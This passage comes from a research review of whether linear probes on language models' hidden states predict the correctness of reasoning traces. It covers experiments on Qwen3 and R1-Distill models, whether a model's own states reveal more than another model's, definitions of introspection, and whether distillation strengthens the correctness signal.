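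Subhnil and colleagues compared a probe with a classifier based on eleven features of the text. They collected 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, far more data than the other studies had. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly above the classifier's 0.78 and 0.77.

They also removed the part of the probe's score that five simple variables could predict: the length of the trace, the difficulty of the problem, its source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer is a number. This lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model, so these variables explain about a quarter of the probe's advantage over guessing. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier's features raised the classifier's AUROC by about 0.04 for both models, a small but statistically reliable gain.

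The hidden states thus contain information that the eleven features miss. The features, however, are crude measures, such as how often the trace backtracks and how long its sentences are. A reader able to follow the mathematics would notice much more, and nobody has tested whether the probe would still outperform such a reader. On the other hand, the probe may have missed useful information, because a setup error made it read an earlier step instead of the final one in about half the traces.

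Memorised questions don't seem to explain the result. When Subhnil and colleagues let attempts at the same problem appear in both the training and test data, the AUROC rose by less than 0.01. They did not report a within-question AUROC, although they had at least four attempts at each problem and could have calculated one.

### Three kinds of failure

A label of "wrong" doesn't distinguish a problem the model cannot solve from one it would solve on another try. To separate such cases, Subhnil and colleagues restarted the models from many points along each failed trace. Let V_t be the chance that a fresh continuation from step t reaches the correct answer, estimated from 8 or 16 continuations. The best value still to come is

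V*_t = max of V_s over all steps s ≥ t

V*_t can only stay the same or fall as the trace goes on. A trace counts as unrecoverable once V*_t is 0.1 or less. This gives three types of failure:

| Failure type | When V*_t reaches 0.1 or less | Share of failures, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed by the probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Before any reasoning | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Failure at a single step | Partway through the trace | 38% | 71% | 81% |
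| Near miss | Never | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe "misses" a failure if it gives a wrong finished trace at least a 50% chance of being right. The miss rates are so high partly because about 83% of the 8B model's traces are right. A well-calibrated probe that is only moderately good at telling right traces from wrong ones will therefore score most traces above 50%, including many of the wrong ones. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

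The probe was more likely to overlook a trace ruined by one step than a near miss, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model, even after adjustment for difficulty, trace length, answer position and the initial chance of success. The probe may be responding to signs of hesitation. A model that makes one decisive mistake may continue smoothly to a wrong answer, while a near miss may contain more visible doubt. The text classifier uses such cues, but Subhnil and colleagues did not measure which failures it misses, so this explanation is untested.

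Token limits may also have affected these categories. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each continuation stopped at 4,096. On a long problem, a continuation from an early step could run out of tokens, and one from a later step could fail because the trace had already gone wrong. The trace would then count as a capability gap even if the model could have solved the problem with more tokens. The 53% that failed under this procedure may therefore overstate the share that was beyond the model.

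#### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe that understood why an answer was wrong might be able to find the mistake. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on finished traces to point to the step after which recovery was no longer possible. They compared it with a rule that uses only length. For a trace with L steps, the rule always picks

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a single fraction fitted on other problems. The rule works fairly well because the fatal step usually comes late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

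For Qwen3-4B, the rule, which uses only the number of steps in the trace, came within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9% of cases, and the probe did so in 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For Qwen3-8B, the only probe tested estimates the chance of success at each step, and it located 43% of the fatal steps, compared with 50% for the rule. Averaging five of the 4B probes did beat the rule, by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training schemes. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about where the mistake is, but labels based on so few continuations may be too noisy to reveal it.

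### Controls missing from the R1-Distill evidence

These results suggest six controls for any study claiming that hidden states reveal whether an individual attempt will be correct. Studies of the R1-Distill models have used some of these controls, though mostly in separate experiments.

| Control | What it rules out | R1-Distill evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions absent from training | Memorised questions | Present in Zhang and colleagues |
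| Baseline that sees only the question | Difficulty and topic | Only for probes read before the reasoning |
| Comparison of attempts at the same question | Everything the attempts have in common | Bulut, for the first 512 tokens of one model |
| Strong text reader given the same tokens | Clues that anyone could read | Missing at intermediate answers |
| Readings before any answer appears | Checking an answer instead of predicting it | Partial: many readings follow an earlier answer |
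| Generous token limit, with unfinished traces reported | Length mistaken for failure | Partial: Zhang and colleagues discard unfinished traces |

The most important gaps are in the main evidence for a correctness signal in these models, Zhang and colleagues' readings at intermediate answers. Their study has no question-only baseline, text reader or within-question test. Its AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.9 measure how well the probes rank answers and may be high enough for deciding when to stop a model, but they don't show how much of that ranking comes from the particular attempt. Yuan and colleagues did a within-question analysis of finished traces, but Bulut points out that some of the differences it found were very small.

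The data from Zhang and colleagues could already support a partial test, because many traces contain both right and wrong intermediate answers to the same question. But when a model corrects itself, the wrong answers come early and the right ones late, so a probe could succeed just by detecting how far the trace has progressed. A proper test needs several traces for each question, compared at similar stages.

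Such a test also needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these are scarce for models that solve most of a benchmark. Bulut sampled each of 128 problems 256 times but could use only 22 of them. Kirin's 73 pairs left an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way. To detect a modest within-question signal in an R1-Distill model, researchers would have to choose questions near the limit of its ability and sample each one many times.

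## Whether a model's own states reveal more than another model's

A probe that predicts a model's correctness from its hidden states does not show that the model has any special knowledge of itself. Another model reading the same text might support an equally good probe. "Self-knowledge" can mean at least four things here, and each needs a different experiment:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
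| The information is present | A probe on the model's own states beats guessing on new questions |
| The information is privileged | That probe also beats one trained on another model's states for the same text |
| The model uses the information | Altering the states changes what the model does, such as whether it rechecks an answer |
| The model can report the information | Its stated confidence follows the information and changes with it |

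The claims get stronger down the table, but evidence for one does not guarantee those above it. A model could report low confidence because its trace is full of corrections, which any reader could see. Hunger is different because, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, people know they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour.

A model's weights and the text so far determine its hidden states, so anyone who has both can recompute them. Any private information in the states must therefore come from the weights, which store what the model has memorised and determine how it processes text. A different model lacks those weights, so it is a reasonable stand-in for an outside observer. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on R1-Distill models using only each model's own states. This tests whether the states contain information about whether the model will be right, but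 not whether another model's states would reveal as much.

### Two large models predicting each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to test questions were right. The questions came from MMLU, the test that MMLU-Redux corrects. Each model learnt to predict whether its own answers were right and, in a separate run, whether the other's were. Training used about 10,000 examples and testing about 3,500. The prediction was the probability the fine-tuned model gave to "yes" when asked about correctness. In one version it saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the full response.

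| Model being predicted | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the response is visible, Qwen judges both models' responses better than Llama does. A model that knows the correct answer can check the response against it, and Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to its greater knowledge. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

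Hiding the response removes most of that advantage. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was then almost the same when Llama predicted itself (77.6%) as when Qwen predicted Llama (78.2%), but always predicting "right" would also be about 78% accurate for Llama. Measured by AUROC, self-prediction beats prediction by the other model by 0.031 for Qwen but trails it by 0.006 for Llama. Averaging these two differences cancels any general difference in skill between the predictors and leaves self-prediction ahead by about 0.013. Two pairs of smaller models give averages of 0.009 and 0.005. These differences are too small to trust, because two reported runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself differ by 0.011.

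Fine-tuning might overwrite any private information a model had, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, but it did worst on its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.794 versus 0.844 on Mistral-7B's.

A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on records of eight models' successes and failures predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. This shows that much of what predicts one model's correctness also applies to others. It doesn't rule out that a model has private information about its own correctness, because the first copy saw much more data in total.

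### How agreement between models can hide private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models they studied succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, with both right on 50% and both wrong on 30%. A probe that detected only whether the second model would be right would predict the first model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. Such a probe could match one trained on the first model's own states without any information specific to the first model.

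Ashuach and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned models. For each one, they trained linear probes to predict its correctness from its own states, from the states of the other two, and from an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for tasks such as search. Every probe read the last token of the question, and the main results average over layers. Their measure is the premium gap:

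premium gap = AUROC(own states) − AUROC(best other model's states)

On the full test sets, a model's own states predicted its correctness only slightly better than another model's states, or no better. Gemma's states were slightly better than the other models' at predicting Gemma's correctness on factual questions. But they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so the advantage may only mean that Gemma represents questions better.

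The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, so the other model's result was always the opposite of the correct prediction. They kept the probes trained on all questions, because a probe retrained on these disagreements could learn to reverse the other model's result. A model's own states now gave better predictions than the other model's, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). On mathematics they gave no advantage.

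The 5% is not a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states close:

(AUROC_own − AUROC_other) / (1 − AUROC_other)

With Qwen3-32B added as another outside source, the AUROC gaps on factual questions for the original three models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. At the best layer, the gaps were larger, from 0.030 to 0.081.

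The absolute scores are low. The reported gaps and percentages imply that probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions when averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. Probes on other models' states were often at or slightly below chance. Even in the domain where Ashuach and colleagues find privileged knowledge, a model's own states only weakly predict whether it will succeed where a similar model fails, or the reverse.

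The gap may also overstate how much private information the target model has. If the other model's states reveal its own chances of success, a probe trained on all questions will learn to use that information, since the two models usually agree. On questions where they disagree, the same information favors the wrong prediction, which could account for part of the gap. Ashuach and colleagues argue that if the disagreement questions are harder, the extra difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but that argument doesn't cover this effect. A more direct test would train one probe on both models' states and measure how much the target's own states add across all questions.

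### Memory, mathematics and timing

Memory retrieval may explain the difference between facts and mathematics. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a minor composer. Any model can detect that the composer is obscure, but whether a particular model has memorised the birthplace depends on its training data and partly on chance. That model's states may show whether the name has triggered a stored fact, while another model's states would show only whether that other model has one.

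The results by layer fit this account. On factual questions, the premium gap is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grows with depth. One would expect recall to build up over the same layers, but Ashuach and colleagues did not intervene on the states to show that recall causes the gap.

Even so, much of the factual signal is probably shared across models, since a famous name in a question is a good sign that almost any model will answer it correctly. On the three factual datasets, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing when each question was replaced with a sentence listing only its names and nouns.

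The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, such as how many steps it needs, and any competent model can represent that. On MATH, the premium gap was between −0.011 and −0.004 for the three original models. Each pair disagreed on at least 2,500 MATH problems, more than on any of the factual datasets, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why a model's own states gave no advantage. The results on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, are much less reliable because each pair disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

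The probe is also further from the answer on mathematics problems, where the models could write up to 2,048 tokens, than on factual questions, where they could write at most 32. Recall may be nearly complete when the model finishes reading a factual question, but when it finishes reading a mathematics problem, it hasn't yet made the mistake that will cause it to fail. The lack of an advantage on mathematics could therefore come from probing too early, and private information about mistakes might appear once the work is under way. Comparing factual questions that need long reasoning with mathematics problems that the model answers immediately would help separate the two explanations.

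### Readings partway through a trace

This limits what the two main studies can show about distilled reasoning models. Neither tested an R1-Distill model or read hidden states during a long trace. Xiao and colleagues did test one distilled model, Qwen3-8B. Given only the question, Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness better than Qwen2.5-7B predicted Qwen3-8B's, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.714. But Qwen3-8B also predicted Qwen2.5-7B's correctness better than Qwen2.5-7B itself did, at 0.751 against 0.719, so most of its lead reflects general skill at predicting correctness.

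A trace could make a model's own states either more or less informative relative to another model's. Partway through a derivation, the model's own states may contain intermediate results it has not written down, or show that two continuations are almost equally likely. But the trace also records much of the reasoning in text that another model can read. If it contains a false equation, a stronger model may be more likely to recognise the mistake.

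Studies of finished text suggest that an outside model's states reveal errors nearly as well as those of the model that wrote the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to detect invented names and other details in long answers. Probes on one model reading another's text usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of probes reading text from their own model. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to locate the token where a false passage begins, and found that an outside model, even a smaller one, could match or beat the model that wrote the text. The models in that study were small and did not write reasoning traces, and one of its three test sets had only 57 such tokens.

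Some evidence also comes from reasoning traces, although it concerns what models can report. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) altered traces and tested whether models noticed. Models detected changes to another model's trace about as well as changes to their own, and none showed a statistically significant difference. They seem to have noticed that the reasoning was abnormal without relying on any special familiarity with their own reasoning.

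Comparing hidden states with text is a weaker test of whether a model's own states reveal more than another model's. After Qwen2.5-3B's first reasoning step, Yuan and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given only word frequencies had 0.59. They conclude that the model conceals its errors. But word frequencies reveal little about whether an argument is sound, and another language model reading the same step might have matched the probe, as DeBERTa matched the one in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*.

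No published test seems to compare a distilled model's own states with another model's during a long trace. Such a test could take fairly little compute. Researchers could take existing traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, pass the same text through R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and train a probe on each model's states at the same points in the text. Both students learnt from the same teacher's traces but started from different models, so if the probe on Qwen's states predicted correctness better, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the style of the reasoning. Researchers would also have to compare traces that answer the same question, to rule out question difficulty as the explanation. The shared teacher might make the students succeed on the same problems more often than unrelated models do, which would make the masking effect worse.

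### What researchers require for introspection

Privileged information in a model's hidden states would not be enough for introspection, which also requires that the model itself can access that information. Researchers disagree about what else introspection requires.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a lenient definition of introspection. A model's report must accurately describe an internal state, and a causal process must link that state to the report. They accept a case in which Google's Gemini correctly inferred its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, even though it could do this by reading its own text. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't do that, and was probably imitating how people describe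 their writing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this bar is too low in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare the temperature case to a patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read. Under their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their tests of four GPT and Gemini models, asking for a "crazy" sentence nearly always led a model to report a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

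*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) also defines introspection by comparison with another model. A model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama reached 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. This is good evidence of privileged access to short answers. When the property depended on a longer output, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write, predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly reports that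 models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations from different models did.

These results do not carry over directly to correctness. As Binder and colleagues note, whether an answer is right depends on an external truth that the model cannot access directly. The model could introspect on something like uncertainty or a failure to recall a fact, which may or may not be a good guide to correctness.

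*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, that dependence must not run through the model's own output, and the model must have represented the state as its own before or while reporting it. To test this, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's states and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets a similar standard. It requires privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model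 monitors its own processing and doesn't just recall a stored fact about itself. In the tests it examines, a linear probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, did as well as the models.

The correctness probes for R1-Distill models satisfy none of these definitions, because an outside classifier makes the prediction and the model produces no self-report. Ashuach and colleagues' factual result provides some evidence of privileged access in ordinary models, but it doesn't involve a self-report either. If a distilled model did state its confidence accurately after a long trace, Comșa and Shanahan could count that as introspection, provided an internal state such as uncertainty had caused the statement. Lindsey would not if the confidence could be inferred from what the model had already written, and a trace of several thousand tokens contains plenty of evidence for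 that inference. For Song and colleagues, the answer would depend partly on how much computation each method required. A second model has to process the whole trace before it can judge it, while the first has already computed its own states. If the first model could use those states with little extra computation, it might meet their definition even if an observer using more computation were equally accurate.

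## Whether distillation strengthens the correctness signal

Probes also predict correctness in ordinary instruction-tuned models, so a signal in a distilled model need not come from distillation. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues compared their MATH probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with one they trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model. The distilled model's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03 on intermediate answers. The chat model's probe did much worse, with lower classification scores and larger calibration errors.

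Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning improves a model's ability to verify its own answers. In their introduction they call the information about correctness "likely acquired" during that training, but in their discussion they write that its precise origins remain unclear. The more cautious statement is right, because the two probes differed in much more than whether the model was distilled.

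### What else differs between the two models

The chat model doesn't write a long trace with several intermediate answers, so Zhang and colleagues treated each of its responses as a single chunk and read the hidden state at the last token. For a fairer comparison, they also scored the distilled model's probe on final answers alone, and the chat model's probe still performed worse.

That adjustment probably leaves a large difference in training data. The 1,000 MATH training problems gave 6,259 labelled chunks for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they would give at most 1,000 examples for a model that writes one response per problem. With a fifth held back for validation, about 800 examples would remain to fit a probe with 4,096 weights, few enough for the probe to memorise them. Chunks from the same problem resemble one another, so the distilled model's effective advantage in data is less than sixfold.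 But its chunks often include both right and wrong answers to the same question, which a single response can't. Training the distilled model's probe on one chunk per problem would have removed the difference in training data.

The models' text differs just as much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote only a few hundred tokens per answer in Afzal and colleagues' study, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes roughly 4,000 on MATH and often checks the same answer several times. A long trace in which the model confirms its result twice gives any reader more evidence about whether the answer is correct than a short solution does. The comparison has no text baseline for either model, so the distilled model's probe may perform better because that model's text is easier to judge.

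The models also fail on different problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solves nearly nine in ten of the test problems, leaving only about 50 wrong final answers. These are probably concentrated among the hardest problems. The chat model solves far fewer, and its failures probably include slips on problems it could have solved. A probe that detects only difficulty would then predict correctness better on the distilled model, even if neither model's states contained anything about the particular attempt.

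Finally, the chat model is the wrong baseline because it isn't the model that DeepSeek distilled. Meta made the chat model from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and DeepSeek made the distilled model from the same base. A gap between the two could mean that distillation strengthened the signal or that Meta's chat training weakened it, and Zhang and colleagues did not probe the base model to find out. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the study already includes, would allow a better comparison because DeepSeek made it directly from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

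The comparison also covers only one pair of models and one dataset, so we can't tell how general the gap is. Yuan and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction in their larger test, where the ordinary model Qwen2.5-3B had a higher full-trace AUROC than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning

The same study includes QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model with the same number of parameters. Comparing the two gives some indication of whether distillation in particular strengthens the correctness signal or whether any training for long reasoning would.

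| Dataset | Macro F1, distilled / QwQ | ECE, distilled / QwQ | Brier score, distilled / QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| MATH | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| AIME | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| KnowLogic | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.19 / 0.15 |

*Probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, from Zhang and colleagues.*

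The distilled model's probes have better macro F1 and Brier scores on the three mathematics datasets, while QwQ-32B's are better on the logic problems. Each model's probes are better calibrated on half of the datasets. The largest gap is on GSM8K, where the correctness of QwQ-32B's intermediate answers seems hard to predict from its states regardless of the probe's training data. A probe trained on KnowLogic reaches an AUROC of only 0.61 on these answers, compared with 0.83 for the distilled model.

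Neither model's lead is well established. The distilled model's AIME scores come from only 25 problems. On KnowLogic, the reported precision and recall imply that about 70% of QwQ-32B's intermediate answers are right, compared with about 60% for the distilled model. Always predicting the success rate would give Brier scores of 0.21 for QwQ-32B and 0.24 for the distilled model, so much of QwQ-32B's lead of 0.04 could come from its higher success rate.

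The signal evidently doesn't require distillation, because QwQ-32B's probes work well on AIME and KnowLogic. We can't tell from these numbers whether distillation produces a stronger signal than reinforcement learning, because Alibaba and DeepSeek used different training data and each probe read text written by its own model. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) has a better design because it compares chat, distilled and reinforcement-learning models that share a base model, but it looks at their expressed confidence rather than their hidden states.

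### Giving every model the same text

A cleaner experiment would separate the model from the text. Researchers could collect R1-Distill-Llama-8B's long traces and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's short solutions to the same questions, then pass both sets of text through three models: the base, the chat model and the distilled model. None of them would generate anything new. For any given text, all three would have the same labels, the same number of examples and the same reading positions. The researchers would train the same kind of probe on each model's states, test it on new questions, and compare it with a strong text reader given the same tokens. Each explanation of the signal predicts a different result:

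| What distillation does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Creates the signal | Only the distilled model's states do better than the text reader |
| Amplifies a signal already there | The base model's states also do better than the text reader, but by less than the distilled model's |
| Produces text that is easier to judge | All three models' states do about equally well, and better on the long traces than on the short solutions |

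The experiment requires training only the probes, and collecting the traces takes little compute. Nobody seems to have published it, though several studies have run parts of it.

The closest study is *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the 2025 correctness probes. It studied models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, using probes on the last layer's state to predict the correct answer to a true/false or multiple-choice question. In the most relevant test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read its own reasoning and reasoning written by a base model and by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When it read another model's reasoning, its probe accuracy moved closer to that model's accuracy than to the level it reached on its own reasoning. The base model's states also became more informative when it read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.

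Extra computation could not explain the improvement, because replacing the reasoning with dots, repetitions of the question or reasoning about an unrelated problem did not help. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the text shapes the states far more than the differences between the models' weights do.

That supports the idea that distilled models write text that is easier to judge, but their probe predicted the right answer to the question rather than whether the trace reached it. A good trace often states the right answer, so a weak model reading one could pass the test by carrying the answer forward, without representing whether the reasoning was sound. The study also had no text reader for comparison. A correctness probe would have to separate traces that end in a right answer from equally confident traces that end in a wrong one, and the weights might matter more for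 that task.

*Reasoning as State Transition* also compares how closely the probe's output matches each model's own success. It scores each question by the probability the probe gives to the correct answer, then uses AUROC to measure how well this score separates the questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong.

| Task | Before reasoning, chat / distilled | After reasoning, chat / distilled |
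|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms, true/false | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Syllogisms, multiple choice | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| House puzzles, true/false | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.62 |
| House puzzles, multiple choice | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| MATH, true/false | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.85 |

*AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.*

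Before the reasoning, neither model's states contain much information about whether it will succeed. Afterwards, the signal is stronger in the distilled model on two tasks, equal on one and weaker on three, which suggests that distillation does not reliably strengthen it. The comparison may be unfair to the distilled model because the probes used at most the first 5,120 tokens, which could cut off a long trace before its answer. Computing the score also requires the answer key, so it cannot be used to predict success on a new question.

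Another partial test compares one student model before and after distillation. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions, then trained linear probes to predict which reasoning steps a judge model had marked as factually wrong. The probes' AUROC was 0.832 before distillation and 0.819 after. With labels from a different judge on fewer questions, it rose from 0.71 to 0.73. The change is small, and its direction depends on the judge.

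Over the same training, the share of the student's steps judged wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, but the errors were no easier to locate from its states.

This pair is suitable because it includes the model the student was trained from. But Qwen3-8B was already a distilled reasoning model, and the extra training taught it to write short solutions averaging seven steps. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to the first distillation, which turns a base model into one that writes thousands of tokens. Each model also processed its own text, and part of both scores came from cruder information. The states predicted whether a step came early or late with an AUROC of about 0.96, and later steps were more often wrong. When the researchers shuffled the correctness labels within each question, the AUROC for predicting them was still about 0.60. Shuffling preserves the number of errors in each question,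 so this score may partly reflect which questions are harder.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, did pass identical traces through the original student, the distilled student and the teacher. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text instead of probing its states. For a sentence of n tokens with probabilities p_k, they used the geometric mean:

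p = exp((1/n) Σ log p_k)

A sentence was attributed to the teacher if the teacher assigned it a much higher probability than the original student did. It was classed as boosted if those two models roughly agreed but the distilled student assigned it a different, usually higher, probability. Together, these two types made up more than 70% of sentences on average, so distillation both added new behaviors and amplified existing ones.

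The mix also differed between right and wrong responses. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a similar 8B model, boosted sentences were more common in wrong responses. In the LIMO-v2 model, they were more common in right responses, at least late in the response. A text reader might be able to use these differences in style, which is another reason to include one in the missing experiment.

### What distillation does to hidden states

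Distillation changes how a model represents the same text. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies students trained on traces with correct final answers and students trained on traces with incorrect ones. All the models processed the same reference traces for 128 held-out MATH problems. The paper compares their late-layer states using linear CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. The two kinds of student were more similar to each other than either was to the base model.

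DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models only on correct reasoning samples. This result makes it less likely that a correctness signal comes from that selection, since training on wrong answers moved the states in much the same way. But CKA compares the overall arrangement of the states, while a correctness probe reads a single direction among thousands. The two students could differ in that direction without much effect on their CKA score.

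A large change in the states also doesn't mean a particular signal has become stronger or weaker. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe prompts, then applied them without retraining to the R1-Distill model and the chat model made from each base. The direction between the average safe and average unsafe prompt rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. On the main test set, the probes' AUROC still changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 after distillation and −0.006 to +0.027 after chat training.

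Some loss would be expected from the rotation alone. If the scores for the two classes form equal bell curves whose averages are d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rotating the classes by an angle θ away from the probe's direction would multiply d′ by cos θ, which leaves 82% to 86% of the separation at the angles found in the distilled models. The transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. Nor was the safety direction unusual. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

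New probes trained on the distilled models beat the base models' own probes by 0.003 to 0.026, and new probes trained on the chat models beat them by 0.016 to 0.052. These gains are small, but differences in text cannot explain them because all the models read identical prompts. The gain was larger for the chat model than for the distilled model in three of the four families, so there is no reason to credit distillation in particular.

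These probes detect harmfulness, not correctness. A prompt is equally harmful whichever model reads it, and Tsatsos took the readings at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Whether an answer will be right depends on what the model does next, so a correctness direction could be much more fragile, or distillation could add one that the base model lacks. A good test would be to use Tsatsos's method, training a correctness probe on the base model as it reads a set of traces and then applying it unchanged to the distilled model as it reads the same traces. If the probe still worked, at least part of the signal would predate distillation.

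There is some evidence that distillation adds features related to checking. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared the 1.5B, 7B and 14B R1-Distill-Qwen models with their base models using a crosscoder, which describes the states of two models with one shared dictionary of features. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half of them from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Each feature has one vector for each model, and the ratio r of the distilled model's vector length to the base model's shows where the feature belongs. They rescaled it as

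r / (1 + r)

so that 0.5 means the models share the feature equally and a value near 1 means that it is almost exclusive to the distilled model. Most features were near 0.5. Those near 1 included features for self-reflection, active where the model doubts its reasoning and often writes "wait", and for verifying a computation.

Baek and Tegmark then removed features that had larger vectors in the distilled model than in the base model and were often active on words such as "wait" and "therefore". The distilled model became much less likely to write those words, while the base model hardly changed. This shows that the features affect the distilled model's behaviour, but the contrast with the base model is partly a result of choosing features with larger vectors in the distilled model. In another test, strengthening a single feature made a distilled model check its answer repeatedly, even for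 "What is 5-1?".

That example also shows why a verification feature differs from a correctness signal. The feature was active and the model kept checking even though the question was very easy. Baek and Tegmark did not test whether any of their features separates right answers from wrong ones.

The features could still help a correctness probe indirectly. Zhang and colleagues' probes may partly detect whether the model is about to write "wait". If a distilled model writes "wait" more often after wrong answers, this would help the probes predict errors.

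### Created, amplified or easier to read

Distillation probably doesn't create the signal from nothing, since probes also predict correctness in ordinary models and in QwQ-32B, though none of those studies rules out question difficulty or visible text as the source. Distillation could still plausibly add habits of self-correction, and with them new features for a probe to use. It is unknown whether the base model would show the same features when reading a trace full of corrections. It might well predict the next "wait" from the pattern in the text.

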